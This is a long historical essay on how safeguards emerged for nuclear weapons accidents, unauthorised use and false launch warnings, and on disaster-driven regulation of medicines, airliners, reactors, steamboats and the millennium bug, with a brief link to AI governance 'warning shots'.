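Even without a deliberate war, a nuclear weapon could explode in an accident, someone could fire one without permission, or leaders could launch missiles because they wrongly believed an attack had begun. Fred Iklé and two colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, warned about the first two risks in 1958. The three risks needed different safeguards, which arrived at very different speeds. Most of the evidence is American, because other nuclear powers have disclosed much less.

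### Accidental detonation

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of the bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion.

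The crash was front-page news, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, disagreed in a secret 1969 memo. He wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He thought a short circuit as the plane broke up could plausibly have bypassed that switch too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, he concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. The memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

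Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear secrecy, notes that Jones was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's power, so he was not trying to make the accident sound worse. Designers include several safety devices in case some fail, and the fourth one did work. But several devices are much safer than one only if they fail independently. A mid-air breakup can defeat several at once because it subjects a bomb to many of the same forces as a deliberate drop.

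In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. In January 1968 a third crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs on board. In both accidents, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Pentagon did not end the flights until after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

In 1968, the Pentagon set safety standards that required the chance of a warhead exploding prematurely in an accident to be below one in a million. In 1972, Sandia worked out how to achieve this. Its design seals the parts that fire the warhead behind two switches, called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters the right information, and the other only when the weapon has followed a suitable flight path. Each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of letting stray electricity through in an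 accident, so if their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is below one in a million. A third part, the weak link, breaks early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, calls this design relatively simple and inexpensive. It still took decades to reach the whole stockpile:

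| Year | Progress on accidental detonation |
| --- | --- |
| 1961 | Goldsboro |
| 1968 | Numerical standard |
| 1972 | Sandia's design |
| 1977 | First bomb with the design enters service |
| 1984 | Modification of older weapons begins |
| 1990 | About 52% of the stockpile has it |
| 2010 | Dismantling of the last W62, a missile warhead without it |

Fixing the known flaw across the stockpile took at least 49 years from the Goldsboro accident, or 38 from when engineers had a solution. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, graded every American warhead from A to D. The W62 got a D, which meant it had none of the main modern safety features. It was still in service when Kristensen, in *Pentagon Misses Warhead Retirement Deadline*, reported that the Pentagon had missed its end-of-September 2009 deadline to retire it.

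Publicity helped get the SRAM-A missile taken off alert. From 1974, experts repeatedly warned that a fire aboard a bomber carrying the missile might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion, but it stayed on alert bombers for another 16 years. In February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress about safety problems, and in late May the *Washington Post* ran six articles on the problems. The defense secretary took the missile off alert in June.

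The rest of the stockpile became safer in large part because the end of the Cold War allowed the United States to scrap thousands of old weapons. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says retirements helped resolve most of the Drell panel's concerns within a few years. Grounding the bombers probably mattered even more than new wiring. Kidder found that 84% of accidents with American nuclear weapons had involved aircraft, and the panel knew of none since 1968 that had scattered plutonium. Grounding the bombers required no new technology, but the Air Force did it only after two more crashes.

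### Unauthorised use

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its European allies. The weapons were formally under American control, but in some places little more than a few American guards could keep an allied pilot from using a bomb. President Kennedy stopped sending more until there was a plan to lock them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

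The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains President Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962 and the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that locks on the weapons might prevent: use by one mentally ill person, a loss of legal American control, unauthorised firing by troops in a crisis, and use by whoever seized a weapon. The available locks would help with the first and third, but they could not fully prevent the last because a thief with enough time might get around them. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, covering both American and allied weapons in NATO. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

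This was quick, apparently mainly because a president wanted it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had thought the existing controls on the weapons were satisfactory, according to a historical account reposted by OpEdNews.

A lock protects a weapon only if access to its code is controlled. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that in an emergency he could give the codes to American officers in the field, which would restore the old level of readiness but also remove most of the protection. The locks on missiles in the United States may also have provided little protection. In 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles (Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963)). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that when the locks were eventually installed, Strategic Air Command set every code to eight zeroes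 so that they would not delay a launch. AMU Edge repeats his account as fact, but the Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code.

The Navy took even longer to require codes for launching submarine missiles. In 1990 the Drell panel found that crews required outside orders to launch their missiles but could physically do so without an outside code. The Navy had resisted codes because a submarine might lose contact with headquarters when it needed one. It added them in 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order.

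### Launch on a false warning

A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. Warning systems therefore had to be sensitive, which made false alarms routine. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give the American figures for the 18 months to June 1980:

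| Level of response | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Routine conferences about unusual readings | 3,703 |
| Conferences about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Conferences with senior commanders | 4 |
| Conferences with the president | 0 |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and dismissed almost all the alarms at the lowest level. But two of the four alarms that reached senior commanders came from faults in the warning system's computers.

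On 9 November 1979, screens at the main warning centre, NORAD in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, of how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told first of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. He didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned that it was a false alarm. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live system.

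Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the screens were. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, gave Carter a calmer account, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown reported that staff at two other command posts had spotted inconsistencies within a minute, because satellites and radars showed no missiles. Officers dismissed the threat in under six minutes. The two accounts could both be true, since a man following events by telephone at home may still have believed the attack was real after people with better information had begun to doubt it.

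Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the chance of a similar incident. Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a different fault caused another false warning of an attack. NORAD constantly sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

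The repairs were fast. The first was a secure telephone line kept open between the command posts, described in a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June. NORAD then changed the test message, added automatic checks and installed a screen that showed its staff what their computers were sending out, which they could not see before. A separate centre for testing software began work that September. It cost $16 million, and officials approved it in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

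On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because operators were running a test recording of a simulated attack just as a satellite appeared. Tests were moved to separate computers only 18 years later, after the same mistake had caused the 1979 alarm. This looks like another case where publicity helped, since news of the 1979 alarm leaked within days and Congress investigated the next one. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) classes the failures of 1979 and 1980 as preventable.

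On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system also mistakenly reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later corrected the system, but the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

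Better communication between governments was the other main safeguard. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link, the "hotline". In 1971 they promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

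Such agreements work only if the message reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Norway and Russia then improved their notification procedures. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

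### Why fear did not make the weapons safe

The public feared nuclear war, but most of the weapons' flaws were secret, so people couldn't demand repairs. The US government also repeatedly denied that the flaws had put Americans in danger, as the South China Morning Post noted when Jones's memo came out. The general danger of nuclear weapons had passed the first of the five steps from attention to safeguards decades earlier, but the danger of a particular bomb's wiring had not.

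Public fear mostly affected things people could see or measure. Alarm about radioactive fallout, including traces in children's milk teeth, helped bring about the 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground. In the early 1980s huge crowds marched for a freeze on new weapons. A freeze would have kept the old, less safe warheads in service unless it allowed them to be replaced.

The armed services also had a reason to resist. A nuclear weapon is supposed to go off whenever the president orders it and never otherwise, and measures that prevent accidental detonation can make the weapon less reliable when it is needed. The official American policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put the requirements first. In 1983 the designers of the Trident II submarine missile could have used an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, but they chose a more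 dangerous one that weighed less. With the safer explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, carry smaller warheads, or fly about 10% less far with the same load.

That was arguably reasonable, because if deterrence prevents wars, a less reliable deterrent also endangers lives, and the Navy thought accidents were unlikely on its isolated bases. But the people weighing the two risks were not neutral. The group that reviewed each weapon's safety always had a chairman from the service that used the weapon, and most of the group's members reported to that service. The Energy Department's senior nuclear weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. A government review in 1988 had already warned that attention to safety had "waned".

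The Drell panel recommended that independent teams look for faults and said that designers should have to prove a weapon safe, the opposite of the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline. The panel also warned against becoming complacent after success or luck, as happened at NASA with the normalization of deviance.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used this history to compare two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One of them, *high-reliability theory*, came from researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are surprisingly rare. They attributed this to backup systems, constant training, a willingness to learn from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

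The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed *normal-accident theory*, thought some accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Sagan added the role of politics, since officers with careers and budgets to protect may hide mistakes or blame them on a cheap chip.

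According to high-reliability theory, adding a backup makes a system safer, but Perrow argues that it may also create a new way to fail. The bomber that crashed near Thule was a backup, circling the base so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar station there. If it had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as in a Soviet attack. The planners had apparently not considered this possibility.

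Sagan had expected high-reliability theory to fit the record better, but he found that normal-accident theory did. Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, two founders of high-reliability research, objected that they had never claimed accidents were impossible, only that some organisations avoid them unusually well. The objection is fair, and Sagan also had to explain why none of the failures he found had led to an unintended explosion or launch. His evidence is strongest on learning, because the repeated test-recording mistake is hard to reconcile with an organisation that learns well from its errors.

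### How close were the calls?

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in "On the Brink—Really?" (2017) that people exaggerate the close calls. He reviewed 37 episodes since 1945, 25 of them crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that none had brought the world to the edge of nuclear war. In his view, leaders have been very cautious about using nuclear weapons, and false alarms that people catch are evidence that safeguards work. Petrov, for instance, had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would also have lacked radar confirmation of an attack.

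Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote that in 1980 the United States had been in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the safety record perfect in one respect, with no accidental nuclear explosions in 45 years.

Others give more credit to luck. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Sagan pointed out that the 1979 and 1980 alarms came at fairly calm moments. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, officers would have had more reason to believe it.

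Tertrais is convincing about many individual episodes, since most would have ended in disaster only if several more things had gone wrong. His argument is weaker for Goldsboro, where no person could have intervened at the last moment. It also does not show that the chance of disaster in each episode was negligible, because an episode with a one in 500 chance of disaster would almost always look well contained.

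The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle whether safeguards have been adequate either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two rival nuclear powers have existed for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be 0.99^77, or about 46%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 77 |
| --- | --- | --- |
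| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 2% | 21% | 79% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

Survival is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. A large enough war might also have left nobody to do the calculation, so people who look back will tend to find no such war, whatever the risk was. The risk has also varied, and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

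Near misses provide evidence about the risk of accidental nuclear war beyond the fact that none has happened. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) combined the rate of false alarms with estimates of how often crises occur and how likely leaders would be to launch in response. Their middle estimate for an accidental war between the United States and Russia was roughly 1% a year, with a 90% range from about 0.02% to 7%. The range is so wide mainly because no leader has ever faced the last decision in their model, whether to launch in response to a false alarm, so they had to guess how often a leader would do so.

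Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China, which has never accepted such limits, is building up its forces. The hotline and the launch-notification agreement do not depend on New START, but without inspections and exchanges of data, each side has less information to help it interpret an unusual warning.

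### The case record

The entries are for the United States unless they name another country. The standard for accidents is that every weapon in service has modern protection against accidental detonation. The standard for unauthorised use is that every long-range missile and bomb needs a code from outside the unit that holds it before it can be used. Nobody has agreed on a standard for false warnings.

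| Entry | Accidental detonation | Unauthorised use | Launch on a false warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | 1958: RAND study | 1958: RAND study | October 1960: radar in Greenland mistakes the rising moon for missiles |
| Wide attention | To the crashes: 1961–1968. To the design flaws: May 1990 | Early 1960s, mostly inside government | November 1979 to 1981 |
| First binding safeguard | 1968: end of airborne alert. 1977: first bomb with the modern design | From 1962: coded locks for weapons in NATO | 1963: hotline. 1980: message checks and separate test computers |
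| Date it became adequate | About 2010 | 1997, when submarines got codes | Not established, since leaders may still have only minutes to decide |
| Harm in the meantime | No nuclear explosion, but aircrew deaths and plutonium scattered in Spain and Greenland | None known | None known beyond the alerts themselves |
| Whether it lasted | Yes | Apparently, though Blair's account casts doubt on the early Minuteman locks | Partly. The hotline survives, but the joint warning centre never opened |

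## Disasters that were followed by new rules

Known flaws in nuclear weapons went unrepaired for decades, but some other conspicuous dangers got a quicker and more lasting response. Famous disasters did much to shape drug testing, air traffic control and reactor inspection in the United States. These cases are the best evidence that society deals with dangers everyone can see.

### Medicines

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

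*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the 239 inspectors and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the medicine. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling a poisonous medicine without testing it was legal, so the FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

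According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress added a section that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, eight months after doctors reported the first deaths.

The 1938 law later protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because she thought the company's safety data were inadequate. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia showed that it caused severe birth defects. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that companies had sold the drug in 46 countries and that it affected over 10,000 children. The American protection was far from complete, because companies could still give unapproved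 drugs to doctors to try on patients. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill that few colleagues cared about, as Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago*. It passed in 1962, after newspapers had made Kelsey famous. Companies now had to report side effects promptly, and a drug no longer went on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object within 60 days. The best-known change, which required companies to prove their drugs worked, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Reformers used a scare to get a change they already wanted, as they did with the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

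West Germany, where thalidomide was invented, responded much more slowly. About 5,000 children were harmed there, but BfArM's *History*, an account by the German drug regulator, says that the country first required proof of safety and efficacy in a 1976 law, which took effect in 1978. The 1976 law came 14 years after the United States acted, although the United States had very few victims. The United States already had an agency with some of the necessary powers and a bill waiting in Congress. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that West Germany had no effective drug law and that its government had little interest in one because it was friendly to a large and admired drug industry.

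### Airliners

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to look out for other aircraft themselves. A government study group had warned six months earlier that air traffic control badly needed improvement, and in 1957 a presidential adviser proposed a single agency to manage civil and military flights. Two more collisions in the spring of 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed another 61 people before Congress created the agency that August.

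The new agency made flying safer, but collisions continued. One over New York in 1960 killed 134 people. After another killed 82 near Los Angeles in 1986, Congress required automatic collision-warning devices, and large airliners had them by the end of 1993. Then in January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other there 85 times in a little over three years, but nobody had acted on the available records.

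Safeguards against bad aircraft design have also weakened. By the 2010s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was letting Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

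Congress tightened aircraft certification rules in 2020 after two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts. Commercial aviation is still extremely safe, which may be part of the problem, because many years with few crashes make it easier to believe that the manufacturer can check its own work.

### Nuclear power stations

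The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A control-room light wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought there was too much water and cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that people nearby received about 1 millirem on average, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

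In 1977 a fault similar to the one at Three Mile Island occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but an operator closed another valve in time. That year an engineer, Carlyle Michelson, wrote a report explaining how the water gauge could mislead operators. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) recounts that the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both had this information and neither gave other plants an effective warning.

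After the accident, the NRC installed direct telephone lines to every plant, required better instruments and training, and set up an office to look for patterns in minor incidents. In December 1979 the power companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million a year. It rated plants against common standards and relied on what one scholar called "management by embarrassment". Emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell steadily after the mid-1980s.

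Self-regulation worked unusually well here because a serious accident at one plant could ruin every company in the industry, and because executives wanted to keep the government from taking over more of the regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry a success but stresses that government regulation backed its self-regulation. In 1987, for example, inspectors learned that operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top managers.

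The accident may get too much credit for making plants safer. Benson's *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that they became safer because earlier political changes had ended the industry's cosy relationship with its regulator and Congress.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had agreed on two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on early warning of accidents and one on assistance afterwards.

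The conventions addressed the Soviet Union's failure to report the accident promptly, but not the reactor's design. Soviet engineers had discovered in 1983 that lowering the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it, and they had not fixed the fault. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Plant operators acted sooner, founding a worldwide association modelled on INPO in 1989.

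In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident got the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 governments adopted a declaration instead. Several countries, including Japan and the United States, tightened their own rules.

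### Steamboats

Boilers on American steamboats exploded in public view for decades before a safeguard worked. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in Congress failed soon afterwards. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. Another explosion in 1830 led the federal government to pay for experiments on boilers. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed its first safety law that summer.

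Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and how many died in explosions. Combining their yearly estimates gives these approximate totals:

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1831–1838 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1845 | 450 | 77 |
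| 1846–1852 | 1,107 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 578 | 28 |

Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the first law sped this up, so the drop after 1838 is weak evidence that the law worked. The second law, passed in August 1852, coincided with a clear break in the trend. There were about 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the roughly 130 expected if the earlier trend had continued.

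The two laws differed in what they asked inspectors to do:

| | 1838 | 1852 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector's pay | $5 per inspection from the boat's owner | From the government |
| Boiler test | No set criteria, so often a quick look | Yearly test with water at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Engineers and pilots | No licence | Licence from the inspectors |
| Main deterrent | Lawsuits and manslaughter charges after an explosion | Power to order changes before one |

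Under the first law, an owner could hire an inspector who would not check carefully. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. The water test was a big improvement because it could expose a weak boiler before steam pressure burst it.

People also understood boilers better by 1852. Many explosions happened at docks, because the pump that refilled the boiler stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A separate pump that kept running solved this, and it spread in the years just before the law. The federally funded experiments had disproved several popular theories of why boilers burst, but their report had a print run of only 500. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a summary. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than the inspections. That is possible, but the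 new pumps and the research findings spread gradually, so they don't easily explain such a sudden drop.

Politics had changed too. Western boat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and the bill had support from both parties. There had also been a run of deadly accidents. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths in seven explosions in the preceding eight months. That is hard to reconcile with Langlois and colleagues' data, which imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the count may include other waters or other kinds of accident.

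The 1852 law didn't prevent the worst steamboat explosion. In April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people, mostly Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. The boat had a hastily patched boiler and was carrying more than five times its legal load. The law had been in force for over a decade, although *Design World* attributes the explosion to a lack of uniform standards.

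### The millennium bug

The millennium bug, which would have made many programs read 2000 as 1900, is a rare case of a danger that led to a huge repair effort without a disaster first. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about it in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

The Year 2000 bug's fixed date created much of the pressure to act that usually follows an accident. Nobody could dispute when the harm would come, and managers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Each company also risked losing its own billing or payroll system, so it had a reason to pay for repairs whatever its competitors did. No industry profited from leaving the bug in place.

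Italy, Russia and other countries that prepared late and spent little also had few problems, as sceptics point out, but they depended less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. Missed repairs did cause errors. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. The most important systems, such as those in banks, probably had to be fixed in advance because waiting for them to fail would have been reckless. Some others, such as office printers, could probably have been fixed cheaply after they failed.

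### Five proposed conditions

Writers on AI governance have compared several of these disasters to work out when a *warning shot*, an event that shows a larger danger is real, leads to an international agreement. One proposal lists five conditions:

1. Capable institutions already exist.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests are aligned.
5. A solution is ready.

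Chernobyl is a good example of a disaster that was followed by new rules. The IAEA had experts and lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War accepted, and the source of the fallout was clear. After Fukushima, the IAEA was again available, the cause was clear and there were plenty of technical remedies, but the accident did much less harm to other countries, and governments did not want new obligations.

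The conditions fit national rules less well. Three Mile Island led to major reforms even though it caused no harm abroad. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did not exist before the accident and took only nine months to set up. Steamboats fit better if state lines count as borders. State laws failed because the boats crossed state lines, and the federal law worked once the causes of accidents were better understood and practical tests were available. But the inspection service that enforced the federal law was new, as INPO was.

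Thalidomide is the hardest case to explain because no treaty followed, even though the drug harmed children in many countries. The cause of the harm was clear by the end of 1961, and the United States had already shown that checking drugs before sale could work, but countries passed their own laws years apart. One explanation is that a country could keep thalidomide out by itself, whereas no country could keep out Chernobyl's fallout. Harm in many countries may lead to a treaty only when those countries need one another's help to stop it.

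Governments can also agree on new rules before the cause of the harm is clear. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what was causing the ozone hole. Experts were still arguing years after Chernobyl over how much to blame the operators and how much the reactor's design. The conventions that followed the accident required agreement only on where the radiation had come from, because they covered only warning and assistance.

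The political condition is the hardest to test because, as with Kingdon's three streams, it is easy to decide afterwards whether it was met. The list is still useful for preparation, because governments can build institutions and develop solutions before a disaster even if they can't arrange the politics.

### Overreaction

A disaster can also lead to too much regulation, or the wrong kind, and nuclear power is the usual example. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* reports that by 1983 American companies had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable victims, but if it caused these delays and cancellations, it led the country to burn much more coal, which kills people every year.

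Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the nuclear power lost after the Three Mile Island accident would have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. They start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but that goal was already out of reach before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Every reactor ordered after 1973 was eventually cancelled. Growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7% a year to about 3% after the early 1970s, leaving companies with too many power stations. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of financing projects that took a decade to build.

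Others put more of the blame on regulation. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the Three Mile Island accident as a sudden and permanent increase in regulation. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites estimates that construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident. These "overnight" costs exclude interest, so expensive loans can't directly explain the rise. The same article notes that France repeatedly built a standard design with remarkably consistent construction times. Koomey and Hultman reply that costs also rose in France, without a similar accident, and that American companies often started building with as little as 10% of the design finished.

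Companies probably stopped ordering reactors mainly because of slow demand and poor planning, since the orders had stopped before the accident. The new rules mattered more for reactors already under construction, where a design change could mean tearing out finished work. Some of those changes may have cost more than they were worth. But the presidential commission on the accident concluded that the main problems were with people rather than equipment. Better training and INPO's inspections were cheap compared with the design changes.

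Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that the higher prices caused 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014 because people cut back on heating. It compares this with about 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation. But closing the other reactors couldn't prevent those 130 deaths, only deaths from a possible second accident. The shutdown therefore looks even worse than the comparison suggests, unless a second accident was both likely and much deadlier.

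Critics make a similar case against the 1962 drug law. Econlib reports that beta blockers, which help people survive after a heart attack, were available in Europe nine years before they were in the United States, and that they could save at least 10,000 American lives a year. That probably overstates the harm from the delay, because large trials confirmed this benefit only in the early 1980s. But the critics are right that regulators get blamed for a bad drug they approve and hardly ever for a good one they delay, and that the people who die waiting are much harder to identify than the victims of thalidomide.

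### The case record

Most of these safeguards became adequate, or close to it, but few came in time by the stricter definition. The rules on drugs, aircraft and steamboats all followed deaths, often after someone had already proposed a similar rule. Three Mile Island was nearly an exception because the accident wrecked a reactor without detectably harming anyone. The millennium bug was the only one of these dangers to get its main safeguards before the first disaster, and the only one with a known date.

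| Danger | First credible warning | First safeguard that worked | Harm in the meantime | Whether it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untested medicines (US) | By 1933, when the FDA was seeking a new law | 1938: proof of safety before sale | Over 100 deaths from sulfanilamide, plus deaths from other drugs | Yes, and Congress strengthened it in 1962 |
| Mid-air collisions (US) | 1955: government study group | 1958: single air traffic agency. By 1993: collision-warning devices | 189 deaths in 1956–1958 and several hundred more by 1993 | Mostly, until the 2025 collision in Washington |
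| Reactor operators misreading a leak (US) | 1977: Davis-Besse and Michelson's report | 1979–1980: new NRC rules and INPO | One wrecked reactor and no detectable health effects | Yes |
| Silence after a reactor accident | April 1986: Chernobyl | September 1986: early-warning convention | Two days' delay in warning other countries | Yes |
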